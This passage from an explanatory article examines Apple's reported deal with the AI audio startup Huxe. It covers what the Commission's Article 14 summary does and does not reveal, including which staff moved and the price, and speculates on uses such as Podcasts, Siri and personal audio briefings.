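The Commission's public summary does not name the employees. They may not include all three founders, and the reports from October do not establish whether Martin, Spielman or Hughes received an offer. It was still unclear who was moving when Bergmann wrote about the deal on November 4, almost five months after Apple's report to the Commission.

The summary was also months old by the time people read it. Apple supplied the information in June, when it may not yet have made the job offers. By October, some employees could have been working at Apple for months, and others could have turned it down. AppleInsider was therefore right to be cautious in writing that Apple "may also be hiring" the staff, even though the headline was wrong about the purchase.

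The price is not public either. Article 14 requires a gatekeeper to report the value of a deal or an estimate of it, so the Commission should have a figure. But it publishes only a non-confidential summary, which covers the companies involved, their business and the nature and rationale of the deal. The Animato summary contains no price and does not explain what Apple wanted the technology for. The nearly $2 billion Apple paid for Q.ai does not indicate the value of the Huxe deal, because Apple bought all of Q.ai.

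Apple has not announced any plans for Huxe's technology. Scott suggests that Apple could add similar features to its Podcasts app, as does Chawake (2026) in *Apple’s Huxe deal could pave the way for AI-generated podcasts*. Bergmann thinks experience with audio would suit voice assistants such as Siri.

Both ideas are plausible. Generating a podcast from a prompt would be the simpler addition, but Apple is better placed than Huxe was to offer a daily briefing. Many iPhone owners already use Apple's mail and calendar apps, and CarPlay would let them listen on the way to work. Apple would still have to decide which emails matter and make sure the hosts described them correctly, and the people who worked on those problems at Huxe could help.

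Apple's new employees could just as easily be working on something else. Apple might need people who know how to turn personal information into a conversation for a speech interface, a health app or a new device, and it does not usually reveal what new employees do. Huxe can still license the same technology to another company, although no second license has been reported.
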